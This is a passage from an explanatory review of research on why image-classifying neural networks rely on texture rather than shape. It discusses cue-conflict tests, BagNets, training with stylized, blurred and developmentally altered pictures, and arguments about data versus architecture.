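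Wolff and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which is that Imagen's classifier first shrinks every picture to 64 × 64 pixels. A grid of that size can hold at most 32 cycles from side to side, so a 224-pixel picture loses every pattern that repeats more often than once in 7 pixels. OpenCLIP doesn't generate pictures, yet its shape bias rose to 0.91 when its test pictures were shrunk in the same way.

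Shrinking is therefore enough to produce a shape bias close to Imagen's, but it can't explain the shape bias of the other two generators that Jaini and colleagues tested. Stable Diffusion had a shape bias of 93% with pictures of 512 × 512 pixels, and Parti had one of 92% with pictures of 256 × 256 pixels. Both also did better than Imagen on pictures that contained only high frequencies, so they could use fine detail even though they classified mostly by shape.

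Changing the text prompts can also shift shape bias. CLIP's shape bias was 57% when Jaini and colleagues averaged over 80 prompts for each category and 80% when they used only one, although the pictures contained the same frequencies. The three generators used a single prompt, which may explain part of their lead over CLIP's usual score.

A generative aim in training may also matter. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) tested networks that learn both to classify pictures and to estimate how probable a picture is. These networks can adjust a picture to make it more probable before they classify it. The adjustment either moved cue-conflict pictures towards their texture or strengthened the preference for shape, depending on the balance between the two aims in training.

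### A blur test on compressed models

If texture bias causes sensitivity to blur, it should help predict which models will lose accuracy on blurred pictures. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, started from this idea when comparing two models that answer questions about pictures and can run on a single graphics card. SmolVLM2 has 500 million parameters and views pictures at a fixed resolution. Qwen2.5-VL has 7 billion parameters, stored at reduced precision, and divides large pictures into more pieces. Erol expected SmolVLM2 to lose more fine detail and therefore more accuracy.

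The results don't support this. On 100 pictures that both models had handled correctly, blur lowered each model's accuracy by 3 percentage points (p = 0.683 for a difference between them). The accuracy of a third model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen, fell by 4 points, which is also evidence against the idea that SmolVLM2's fixed resolution is a particular handicap.

However, the test was too weak to refute the hypothesis. With three errors per model, the true loss could plausibly lie anywhere from 0 to 7 points. The blur was also milder than stated, because Erol cut the bell curve off at 5 × 5 pixels, which reduced its standard deviation from 2 pixels to about 1.3. Erol didn't measure either model's shape bias, so the experiment can't show whether texture bias was related to the losses.

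### Networks that follow shape and still fail under blur

Geirhos and colleagues found that training on repainted photographs raises networks' shape bias and also makes them more robust. Many readers concluded that the increase in shape bias causes the increase in robustness. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested this directly by looking for ways to produce one without the other.

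They trained a ResNet-18 on each of several versions of 20 ImageNet classes. One version contained edge maps, which show an object's contours as white lines on black. In others, the edge maps or the photographs were repainted in the style of a painting, and one version laid repainted edge maps over ordinary photographs. Each network then trained on ordinary photographs, and all reached about 87% accuracy on undamaged pictures. The table gives the counts of their answers on 100 cue-conflict pictures and their average accuracy on the 15 kinds of damage in ImageNet-C. The shape bias is calculated from the counts.

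| Training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on damaged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Repainted edge maps over photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Mummadi and colleagues measure shape bias by counting shape answers, which ranks the network trained on edge maps above the one trained on repainted photographs. The usual ratio reverses that order. By either measure, though, training on edge maps greatly increased shape bias but made the network slightly less robust, and the most robust network had only a moderate shape bias. They conclude that the variety of styles in the training images makes networks robust, and that shape bias is mostly a by-product.

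On a larger set of 400 cue-conflict pictures, the network trained on photographs gave 63 shape answers and the one trained on edge maps gave 193. On photographs with Gaussian blur, their accuracy was almost the same, at 43.0% and 44.5%. This is consistent with how blur affects thin lines. A network can learn shape from sharp contours, which blur then removes.

Mummadi and colleagues also showed that the ordinary network had already learned features that survive blur. They kept its filters fixed and used blurred photographs to retrain only the normalisation layers, which set how strongly each feature map counts. Accuracy under blur rose from 43.0% to 77.3%. Retraining the same layers on repainted photographs raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130. Both weaknesses therefore come partly from how the network weights its features, although the two experiments used different pictures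 to correct the weights.

Texture bias and sensitivity to blur were loosely related across the 48 ResNet-50s that Gavrikov and Keuper studied. The researchers filtered pictures to keep only the lowest 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of frequencies and measured the average share of its normal accuracy that each network kept. Networks with a stronger shape bias tended to keep a larger share (rank correlation 0.66). Adversarially trained networks may account for some of this correlation, since such training tends to raise both shape bias and the share of accuracy kept.

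Two of the networks go against the trend. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs followed shape almost four times as often as an ordinary ResNet-50 (a shape bias of 0.81 versus 0.21), but it kept less of its accuracy without the high frequencies (56% versus 63%).

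## Why do trained networks come to rely on fine local detail?

Some researchers attribute CNNs' reliance on fine local detail to the training pictures, and others attribute it to the architecture. If the pictures are responsible, a different training set should be enough to change what a network relies on, but not if the cause is the CNN's small filters and pooling. The first argument for the pictures being responsible is that a network needs to see very little of a photograph to classify it.

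### A classifier that sees only small patches

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNets, networks that can't use global shape. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its 3 × 3 filters replaced by 1 × 1 filters. A 1 × 1 filter combines the feature maps at a single position, so it doesn't widen the receptive field. The three versions of BagNet have final receptive fields 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide, compared with 483 for an ordinary ResNet-50. In a 224 × 224 pixel photograph, a 33 × 33 patch covers about 2% of the picture.

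A BagNet scores each patch for every class, without using the rest of the picture, and then averages the scores. Suppose a photograph had just three patches, showing an ear, some fur and the corner of a sofa. If their scores for "tabby cat" are 5, 4 and 0, and their scores for "studio couch" are 0, 0 and 6, the averages are 3 and 2, so the answer is "tabby cat". Rearranging the patches would not change the answer, because the average doesn't depend on their positions. Likewise, a picture of five loose wheels would give more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a whole bicycle.

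With 17-pixel patches, the correct class was among the top five answers for 80.5% of ImageNet photographs, about the same as for AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches, this rose to 87.6%, compared with 90.1% for VGG-16. Older models that counted local features and ignored their positions had reached at most 75%.

The separate scores also show which patches matter most. BagNets recognise flamingos by their beaks and typewriters by their keys. They often recognise the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. Many of these clues are small parts rather than textures, which fits Burgert and colleagues' finding that a standard ResNet-50 relies mostly on local shape.

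BagNets show that local detail is almost enough to classify ImageNet images, but ordinary CNNs may work differently. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs with the texture method of Gatys and colleagues, VGG-16's top-five accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found the scrambled pictures much harder to recognise. This comparison favours VGG-16, because the method preserves the statistics of a VGG network's feature maps.

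Brendel and Bethge hid several patches of a photograph, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the effect of hiding them all is the sum of the separate effects, as long as the patches are far enough apart. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches more than 30 pixels apart, but less true of deeper networks. So deeper CNNs combine distant parts of a picture to some extent, even though classifying ImageNet images hardly requires it.

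### The case for training data

A CNN might ignore global shape because it can't learn to use shape, or because it doesn't need to. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on images with conflicting shape and texture. The labels gave the shape in one version of the task and the texture in the other.

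The clearest results came from Navon figures, in which small copies of one letter form a large letter. A large H made of small S's has the shape H and the texture S. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed fewer pictures and less training to learn the large letter than the small one. A BagNet with 17-pixel patches learned the small letters better, which suggests that the large ones can't be read from small patches. Hermann and colleagues concluded that the texture bias comes from training on ImageNet, then looked for the part of the training that causes it.

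Part of the reason is random cropping, a standard way to get more variety from a set of photographs. Each time a photograph is used in training, the program cuts out a random rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of its area and enlarges it to 224 × 224 pixels. On a 224-pixel photograph, the smallest square crop is about 63 pixels wide, and nearly half of all crops cover less than half the picture.

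A small crop of a cat photo might contain only part of the cat's flank, but its label is still "tabby cat". Most crops that contain any of the cat contain fur, but few contain its whole outline, and the visible part of the outline changes from one crop to the next. Cropping therefore makes fur a more reliable clue than shape.

When Hermann and colleagues trained on the centre of each photograph instead of random crops, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4% and AlexNet's from 28.2% to 37.5%. It rose by about 5 percentage points in two other networks. Shape bias rose steadily as they increased the minimum size of the random crops, which supports their explanation. But all four networks still followed texture most of the time without random crops, so random cropping strengthens the texture bias rather than creating it. Centre crops lowered ImageNet accuracy by 3 to 9 percentage points.

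The researchers then distorted the colours of the training pictures, which makes colour a less reliable clue, and added blur and noise, which hide fine detail. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 as they added one change after another. The shape and texture columns give the share of all cue-conflict pictures that the network classified by each cue.

| Training | Shape | Texture | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
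|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| + Gaussian blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the area | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| + each alteration on 75% of pictures, not 50% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| + three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

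Shape answers more than tripled, so the higher shape bias doesn't come only from a loss of texture answers. The architecture stayed the same, so changing the training pictures can turn a texture-biased CNN into one that mostly follows shape, although 62.2% is still far below the 95.9% that Geirhos and colleagues measured in people. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) also reports a significant shape bias from training that imitated only the development of human contrast sensitivity.

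A network's reliance on texture probably depends more on how its training images are altered than on its training task. ImageNet's labels could encourage this reliance, because a network may need to look at the coat to tell similar dog breeds apart. Hermann and colleagues tested this by training networks on tasks that need no labels, then training a new classifier on top of the finished filters. A ResNet-50 trained to detect how far a photograph was rotated had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for one trained on labels. Another, trained to match altered copies of the same photograph by a method called SimCLR, reached 37.0%. But ordinary training on labels reached 40.4% when the images were altered in the same way.

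Changing the architecture had mixed effects. When the researchers replaced every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention, which weights nearby positions according to their content, shape bias hardly changed (20.2% compared with 23.2%). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each attention layer still covered a region only 7 positions wide. Three networks modelled on the primate visual cortex had shape biases ranging from 14.9% to 36.7%.

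Hermann and colleagues conclude that the training data matter most. Their alterations to the data raised shape bias by 43 points when combined, but the largest single step in the table, limiting how small the crops could be, added only about 13. Training ResNet-50 to detect rotation instead of labels raised its shape bias by about 10 points. Among 16 networks that they trained with the same settings, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also had a higher shape bias. *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (2023) found the same trend in more than 600 models, with large differences between families of models, so architecture probably has some influence too.

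### The case for architecture

Kayyam (2026) argues in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that texture bias is built into convolution and that more data won't remove it. The argument rests on CNNs' use of small filters and pooling.

A small filter covers only a few pixels, so the first layers of a CNN detect edges and fine patterns. Baker and colleagues similarly point out that early convolutions are well suited to detecting the direction and curvature of short pieces of contour. Texture can be recognized from little more than these local features, whereas global shape emerges only after many layers have combined them. Pooling then discards exact positions, which matter for shape but not for texture.

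Hermann and colleagues found some evidence for the effect of pooling. They trained a simple classifier to identify either the shape or the texture of cue-conflict pictures from the last feature maps of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. It was right 66.2% of the time for shape and 80.9% for texture. Its accuracy for shape fell when it was given only the average of each map. The feature maps therefore contain a good deal of information about shape, but averaging them loses some of it just before the network calculates the class scores.

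Kayyam's experiment removes the peculiarities of ImageNet. It uses pictures of 28 × 28 pixels, in which every square has stripes and every circle has dots. The size and position of the object vary at random. Since the pairing never changes during training, a network can get every answer right from the shape alone or the texture alone. After training on 5,000 of these pictures, each network faced four kinds of test:

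- The object had its usual shape and texture.
- The textures were swapped, so that squares had dots and circles had stripes.
- The texture filled the whole picture, with no object.
- The object had its usual shape but no texture.

Kayyam trained four kinds of network, ten times each: a CNN, a sparse CNN that keeps fewer of its units active, a transformer, and a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit takes input from all the units in the previous layer. All were nearly perfect on the usual pairing of shape and texture. When the textures were swapped, their accuracy collapsed because their answers followed the texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. The sparse CNN relied on texture less than the others did, except on textured digits and clothes.

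The training set had no dog breeds and no random crops, and its textures were no more reliable than its shapes. ImageNet's statistics therefore can't be the only possible cause of texture bias.

But the experiment doesn't show that convolution is the cause, because the multilayer perceptron was also biased toward texture. It has no small filters that slide over the picture, and Kayyam writes that any reliance on texture in such a network "must emerge from data alone". The transformer, which can compare distant patches from its first layer, was biased toward texture too. If networks with and without convolution behave the same way, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as the pictures or the training method.

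The pictures are also small enough that many of the objects fit entirely within the CNN's receptive field. Three 3 × 3 convolutions, with a 2 × 2 pooling step after each of the first two, give a receptive field 18 pixels wide. A small receptive field is therefore unlikely to explain why the CNN did not use shape.

Shape is also a weak clue at this scale. A circle 10 pixels across covers about 79 of the 100 pixels in a square of the same width, so the two shapes differ only in the corners, while the stripes and dots differ over the entire surface. The networks may have relied on texture simply because the textures in these pictures were easier to tell apart than the shapes.

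### Predictions that separate the two explanations

If the training data cause the texture bias, a CNN should rely on whichever cue is more useful in its training images, and it should learn shape when shape is the only cue available. If convolution and pooling cause the bias, a CNN should favour texture even when both cues are equally useful, and it should have trouble learning from shape alone. Networks without convolution should also be less biased towards texture in that case.

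Results conflict on which cue networks favour when shape and texture are equally useful. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used pictures 224 pixels wide, with ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. The shapes filled a region of up to 128 pixels, while a patch of 10 × 10 pixels was enough to identify each texture. When shape and texture both predicted the label perfectly, AlexNet and ResNet-50 represented shape more strongly than texture after training. The researchers measured how accurately a simple classifier could identify each cue from the late layers, but didn't test which cue the networks would follow when the two conflicted. Still, a built-in preference for texture should have produced the opposite result.

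The trained networks relied most on colour, then shape, then texture. The cues ranked in the same order by how easily a simple classifier could read them from an untrained network with random weights. Training seems to have favoured the cue that was already easiest to extract.

Jarvers and Neumann (2024), in *Teaching deep networks to see shape*, got a different result with pictures 112 pixels wide. In one task, horizontal rectangles had stripes that slanted forwards and vertical ones had stripes that slanted backwards. In others, the second cue was colour, or the shapes were the letters L and T. VGG-19, ResNet-50 and two transformers learned every task from colour or texture. They were at or very close to chance when only shape remained, and they followed the other cue on almost every conflict picture. Tiny pictures therefore can't be the whole reason for Kayyam's result. Convolution can't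 be either, because the transformers had the same bias.

Jarvers and Neumann then trained new networks on plain grey shapes, with no colour or texture to learn from. Chance is 50%.

| Network | Picture width | Horizontal or vertical | L or T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 18 pixels | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 18 pixels | 55.4% | 51.9% |
| VGG-19 | 112 pixels | 98.2% | 84% |
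| ResNet-50 | 112 pixels | 75.5% | did not learn |
| Two transformers | 112 pixels | 50% | 50% |

The networks built on convolution learned shape best, which is the opposite of what the architectural explanation predicts. Architecture does matter, since ResNet-50 failed at a task that VGG-19 mostly learned, but convolution seems to help. The transformers failed, but both learned the same tasks after first training on ImageNet, so they are capable of using shape.

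These shapes are so simple that a network can tell a tall rectangle from a wide one without working out how several parts fit together, so CNNs could still have trouble with the global shape of a cat. Even so, VGG-19 ignored shape when colour or texture also gave the right answer, although it could learn the shapes almost perfectly when shape was the only cue.

### Why texture may be easier to learn

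Jarvers and Neumann traced this preference to the way networks learn. Training usually averages the weight changes calculated for each picture in a small batch, then applies the result. A network learns a cue quickly when it leads to the same weight changes for many pictures, because changes that differ from picture to picture partly cancel.

Every red rectangle changes a filter for red in much the same direction. How it changes a filter for vertical edges depends on the rectangle's colour and the grey of the background, since the same edge can run from light to dark or from dark to light. Suppose four pictures would change a weight in the red filter by +1 each, and a weight in the edge filter by +1, −1, +1 and 0. The average changes are 1 and 0.25, so the network would learn red four times as fast as vertical edges.

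To test this idea, Jarvers and Neumann grouped pictures by how similar their weight changes were. In small CNNs that had learned colour or texture, the groups matched the classes significantly better than in CNNs that had learned shape. This explanation could also account for the bias of perceptrons and transformers, which also learn from averaged weight changes. Jarvers and Neumann acknowledge that the explanation may not carry over from simple coloured shapes to photographs.

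How much of the picture a cue covers also matters. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how reliably a cue predicts the label from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. They trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square, with the colour of each serving as a cue to the label. The network relied too much on the larger object's colour, even when it was the less reliable cue. Texture has a similar advantage over outline, since an object 100 pixels square has 10,000 pixels of surface but only about 400 along its edge.

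They also derived a rule for an idealised network with two layers. With some approximations, the network relies more on the cue for which

a · μ

is larger. Here a is the availability of the cue, and μ measures its reliability, as the number of standard deviations between a class's average value and the boundary between the classes. A cue that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 80% of the time has a μ of 0.84. The less reliable cue therefore wins if it is more than about 1.5 times as available. A purely linear network has no such bias towards the more available cue, but one with the standard step of replacing negative values with zero does. That step is found in most neural networks, with or without convolution.

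Training data and architecture can both affect how much a network relies on texture rather than shape. Random crops make the outline less reliable, and average pooling makes the arrangement of parts harder to recover. The evidence for data is stronger, because training the same ResNet-50 architecture on different images reversed its texture bias, while networks without convolution still had one. Kayyam is probably right that ImageNet isn't the only source of the problem, but the experiments suggest that how networks learn matters more than their small filters.

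### Would the same data give networks a human bias?

If people prefer shape only because of the pictures they have seen, seeing different pictures should change that preference. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, taught people and a ResNet-50 to sort new objects, built from coloured patches, into five categories. Shape identified the category in 80% of the training pictures, while another cue, such as the colour of one segment, identified it in all of them.

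People still learned the shape. When only the more reliable cue remained, they scored between 18% and 24%, close to the 20% expected by chance. The exception was the colour of the whole object, which most participants used instead of shape. The ResNet-50 relied almost entirely on the more reliable cue every time, even after training on repainted photographs had given it a shape bias, and even when the researchers allowed only its last layer to change.

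The data explanation predicts this for a network, but not for people. In another experiment the objects had no consistent shape, and people still couldn't learn to use the colour of a single segment, even when the researchers told them what to look for. Malhotra and colleagues suspect that limits on human memory contribute, since a person has to keep track of several colours and categories at once. The participants also had a lifetime of experience, which a few hundred new pictures may not outweigh. But if memory limits help produce the human preference for shape, then training a CNN on the pictures that people see won't necessarily give it the same preference.

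## Does training on altered pictures make networks see more like people?

Changing the training pictures is the simplest way to make a network see more like people, because it leaves the architecture alone. A new architecture is worth its added complexity only if it does better than an ordinary network with better training. Retraining can raise a CNN's shape bias from about a third to 90%, close to the human level, and it can make a CNN nearly as tolerant of blur as people are. But the two improvements don't always occur together, and the largest gains in shape bias usually come with some loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs.

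### Repainted photographs

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that ResNet-50 relied on texture because texture was enough to classify ImageNet, so they made a training set in which texture was useless. They converted every ImageNet photograph to the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, and called the result Stylized-ImageNet. A lemur keeps its outline, but its fur may take on the brushstrokes of a seascape. The next lemur photograph gets the style of a different painting, so the brushstrokes don't help identify the class.

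The method that produced the cat with elephant skin would have taken far too long for 1.3 million photographs. Geirhos and colleagues used a faster one called AdaIN, which passes the photograph and the painting through a CNN and adjusts each of the photograph's feature maps:

new response = s_p · (F − m) / s + m_p

Here F is a filter's response at one position in the photograph, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of its responses over the whole photograph. The corresponding values for the painting are m_p and s_p. If F is 6, m is 2 and s is 2, the response is two standard deviations above the mean. With m_p = 1 and s_p = 0.5, the new response is 2, which is again two standard deviations above the mean. Places that stood out in the photograph still stand out, which preserves the shape, while the overall strength of each feature comes from the painting. A second network turns the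 adjusted maps back into a picture. Using a different method for training than for the cue-conflict test also reduced the risk that a network would do well on the test just because it was used to the procedure.

After training on the repainted pictures, ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22%. AlexNet and VGG-16 also became more biased towards shape. The repainted pictures were harder to classify, as intended. ResNet-50 had the right class among its top five answers for 79.0% of them, compared with 92.9% of photographs when trained on photographs. Small patches were no longer enough to classify most pictures, and the score of a BagNet limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels fell from 70.0% to 10.0%.

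The network trained on repainted pictures still had the right class in its top five for 82.6% of ordinary photographs, while one trained on photographs did so for only 16.4% of repainted pictures. Part of this difference may arise because Geirhos and colleagues began the training on repainted pictures with a network already trained on ImageNet photographs.

They also trained ResNet-50 on both kinds of picture together, and in one case added a final round of training on photographs alone. The table shows the results. Detection measures how well a system built on the network finds objects and draws boxes around them. The last three columns give errors on ImageNet-C relative to AlexNet's, so lower is better.

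| Training pictures | ImageNet accuracy | Detection | All 15 kinds of damage | Defocus blur | Zoom blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7% | 74.7% | 79.9% |
| Repainted | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3% | 88.8% | 90.9% |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3% | 69.6% | 80.5% |
| Both, then photographs | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8% | 71.7% | 79.7% |

Training only on repainted pictures lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points and did not make the network more robust on average. It did better on noise but worse on most kinds of blur, on brightness changes and on JPEG compression. In separate tests with other distortions, it did better than the ordinary network on almost everything except blur. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain an unusual amount of fine detail, and that the network came to rely on sharp edges.

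Training on both kinds of picture together worked better. It improved robustness to 13 of the 15 kinds of damage, including defocus, and lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. The final round of training on photographs raised accuracy slightly above the ordinary network's but removed more than half of the gain in robustness. The shape bias of 81% was measured in the network trained only on repainted pictures, which is the least accurate of the four.

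### Blurred photographs

Nobody grows up seeing the world repainted by thousands of artists, so Stylized-ImageNet can't explain how people come to prefer shape. Blur is a more realistic candidate, because people see it every day and ImageNet contains little of it. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained eight CNNs, including AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-101, on greyscale ImageNet pictures 224 pixels wide. They trained each one from scratch in three versions:

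- The standard version saw only sharp pictures.
- The weak-blur version saw sharp pictures 69% of the time, a blur of σ = 1 pixel 21% of the time, and blurs of σ = 2 to 5 for the rest. These proportions came from eye-tracking measurements of people who were making a sandwich, ordering coffee or walking. Jang and Tong estimated how out of focus each object had been just before the person looked at it.
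- The strong-blur version saw blurs of σ = 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels equally often, to imitate the loss of resolution away from the centre of gaze.

Networks trained with strong blur followed shape in over 60% of their shape-or-texture decisions. Weak blur produced only a small shift toward shape, although the shift occurred in all 16 categories. When Jang and Tong showed the networks stripes of different widths, the filters in the strong-blur networks responded most to the coarsest stripes and those in the standard networks to the finest.

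Strong blur training also helped with damage other than blur. The networks became significantly more accurate on 14 of 19 kinds of damage from an extended version of ImageNet-C, including pixelation, JPEG compression and four kinds of random noise. This is surprising because Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that training on one distortion rarely helps with another. A likely reason is that training on blur makes a network rely more on coarse features, which fine-grained noise disturbs less. Strong blur training didn't help with fog, frost, snow or reduced contrast.

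Robustness to adversarial attacks improved much less. Under one type of attack, accuracy rose only from 4.5% to 12.0%.

Jang and Tong then asked whether blur training makes networks process pictures more like the brain does. They used brain scans of ten people who had looked at normal, blurred and fine-detail-only pictures of objects. For every pair of pictures, they measured how similar the two responses were in a brain area and in each layer of a network, then correlated the two sets of similarities. Over all three versions together, blur-trained networks matched both the early and the later visual areas better than standard networks did.

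They also matched the early areas better on the fine-detail pictures, which they had never seen in training. The early areas responded similarly to different objects in these pictures, whereas the responses of standard CNNs differed too much from object to object. Recordings from single cells in monkeys support only part of the result. Strong blur training improved predictions for the first two visual areas, V1 and V2, but not for the later areas V4 and the inferotemporal cortex, where cells respond to whole objects.

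Two further experiments suggest the benefit doesn't depend on one architecture or one kind of blur. Three transformers also gained in shape bias and robustness from blur training. So did an AlexNet trained on a mixture of sharp pictures and pictures that were sharp in the middle and increasingly blurred towards the edges. Jang and Tong call the loss of performance from blur training minimal and recommend such training for most computer-vision applications.

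### Why an earlier study found so little

Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, trained AlexNet on about 40,000 photographs in the 16 everyday categories. Blurring a random half of the pictures with σ = 4 made the network about as tolerant of blur as the people they tested online, even at blur strengths not used in training. But its shape bias rose only slightly and stayed far below the human level.

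The results most likely differ because the blurs differed in strength. Coarse textures such as tabby stripes remain visible enough for a network to use after a blur of σ = 4, but a blur of σ = 8, which Jang and Tong applied to a fifth of their pictures, almost erases them. Jang and Tong's comparison supports this explanation, because their weak-blur networks also showed only a small shift. Another of Yoshihara and colleagues' networks supports it too, because it trained only on blurred pictures and had a higher shape bias than the one trained on a mixture.

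Cropping may also have contributed. Yoshihara and colleagues cropped their training pictures at random, while Jang and Tong only resized, rotated and flipped theirs. Hermann and colleagues had found that random crops strengthen texture bias.

The number of classes doesn't seem to explain the difference. When Yoshihara and colleagues trained AlexNet on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, blur had even less effect on shape bias. However, this network rarely recognised either the shape or the texture in the cue-conflict pictures, so its shape bias was calculated from few answers.

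Yoshihara and colleagues also looked at how one network can handle both sharp and blurred pictures. It might process them separately, in effect as two networks, or it might extract features that both kinds share. They gave each network a sharp picture and a blurred copy and correlated its responses to the two in each layer. In the first layer, the correlation was 0.84 after mixed training and 0.76 after training on sharp pictures only. In the following convolutional layers, it stayed high after mixed training but fell steadily after training on sharp pictures only. These results favour shared features and show that mixed training changes more than the first filters.

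### Does it help to start with blur?

A newborn's sight is blurry and takes years to reach adult sharpness. Some researchers think the early blur is useful, because an infant who can't see fine detail has to learn how the large parts of a face or object fit together. Children who have had cataracts removed can have lasting trouble perceiving how these parts are arranged, perhaps because they missed part of the normal progression from blurry to sharp vision.

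Vogelsang and colleagues tested this idea in 2018 by training a CNN on faces that changed from blurred to sharp during training. According to Yoshihara and colleagues, it learned to recognise faces over a wide range of blur, while a network trained only on sharp faces could recognise only sharp ones. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* (2025) reports that the blurry-to-sharp network's first-layer filters responded to lower spatial frequencies and so combined information from larger areas of the picture.

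The benefit didn't carry over to objects. Jang and Tong found in 2021 that a network trained on ImageNet pictures that went from blurry to clear could tell blurred objects apart at first, but soon lost this ability as the pictures became sharper. *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency*, by Avberšek, Zeman and Op de Beeck (2021), reported the same problem. That study and one by Yoshihara and colleagues both found that networks stayed tolerant of blur if blurred and sharp pictures were mixed throughout training.

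Faces and objects probably give different results because coarse features are enough to tell faces apart, while fine features work better for ImageNet objects. A network trained on faces therefore gains little from replacing its coarse features when the pictures become sharp. Once all the pictures are sharp, training adjusts the weights only to improve accuracy on them, and nothing preserves what the network learned from blurred ones. In Yoshihara and colleagues' version, the last 20 of 60 passes through the training set contained only sharp pictures. Neither different learning rates nor up to twice as many passes made the network noticeably more tolerant of blur.

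Early blur may still be useful to infants despite this failure. People may forget less than these networks do, and they continue to see blurred views throughout life. Yoshihara and colleagues suggest protecting the weights that matter most for blurred pictures, or showing some of those pictures again later. The second method would be much like training on a mixture of blurred and sharp pictures.

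Blurring pictures early in training may have benefits besides tolerance of blur. In *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023) varied whether training began with blurred pictures, how quickly the blur decreased, and whether the pictures had colour. They found that early blur helped a network learn categories.

### A developmental diet

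Infants have blurry sight, need stronger contrast than adults do, and see colours poorly. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, imitated all three limitations. They collected measurements of human sight from birth to the age of 25, fitted a smooth curve to the measurements of each ability, and used the curves to alter the training pictures. A network trains first on pictures altered to match a newborn's sight, and the pictures gradually change to match an adult's.

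To imitate acuity, they use Gaussian blur. For a picture w pixels wide and a visual acuity x, the blur has a width of

σ = 4 · (20/600) · w / (100 · x)

An acuity of 20/600 means a person has to stand 20 feet away to see what someone with normal sight can see from 600 feet. For a picture 224 pixels wide, this acuity gives a σ of about 9 pixels, and normal adult acuity (20/20) gives about 0.3.

For contrast sensitivity, the program splits the picture into waves of different spatial frequencies and removes all those with a power below a threshold:

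T = P · β · (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

P is the power of the strongest wave in the picture, t is the simulated age in months, and C is contrast sensitivity at that age, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants β and λ set how strict the threshold is at birth and how fast it falls. If β is 0.0001 and λ is 100, then at 50 months, with C = 0.5, the program removes every wave with less than 1/20,000 of the strongest wave's power. At 200 months, with C = 0.9, the threshold is ten times lower, at 1/200,000.

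For colour, each picture is a mixture of its greyscale and full-colour versions, and the share of colour grows from 0% at birth to 100% in adulthood.

Lu and colleagues tried 48 combinations of β, λ and the number of months that pass during each epoch (one pass through the training set). At one month per epoch, a network needs 300 epochs to reach age 25, and at four months it needs 75. They chose three versions, one that favoured accuracy, one that favoured shape and one in between, and trained ResNet-50s on ecoset, 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories.

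With ordinary training, the network had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. The version that favoured accuracy raised shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. The balanced version reached a shape bias of 83% but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, and the version that favoured shape reached 90%. A network can therefore gain a moderate shape bias without losing accuracy, but accuracy fell when the bias came close to the human level.

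These scores are medians over the 16 shape categories, so they aren't exactly comparable with the averages for other networks. Lu and colleagues also chose the three versions by their results on the cue-conflict pictures, which could have made the scores too high. However, they made that choice with a smaller training set, and the same settings also produced much higher shape bias than ordinary training on ecoset and ImageNet. The balanced version also raised shape bias in eight other architectures, including two transformers.

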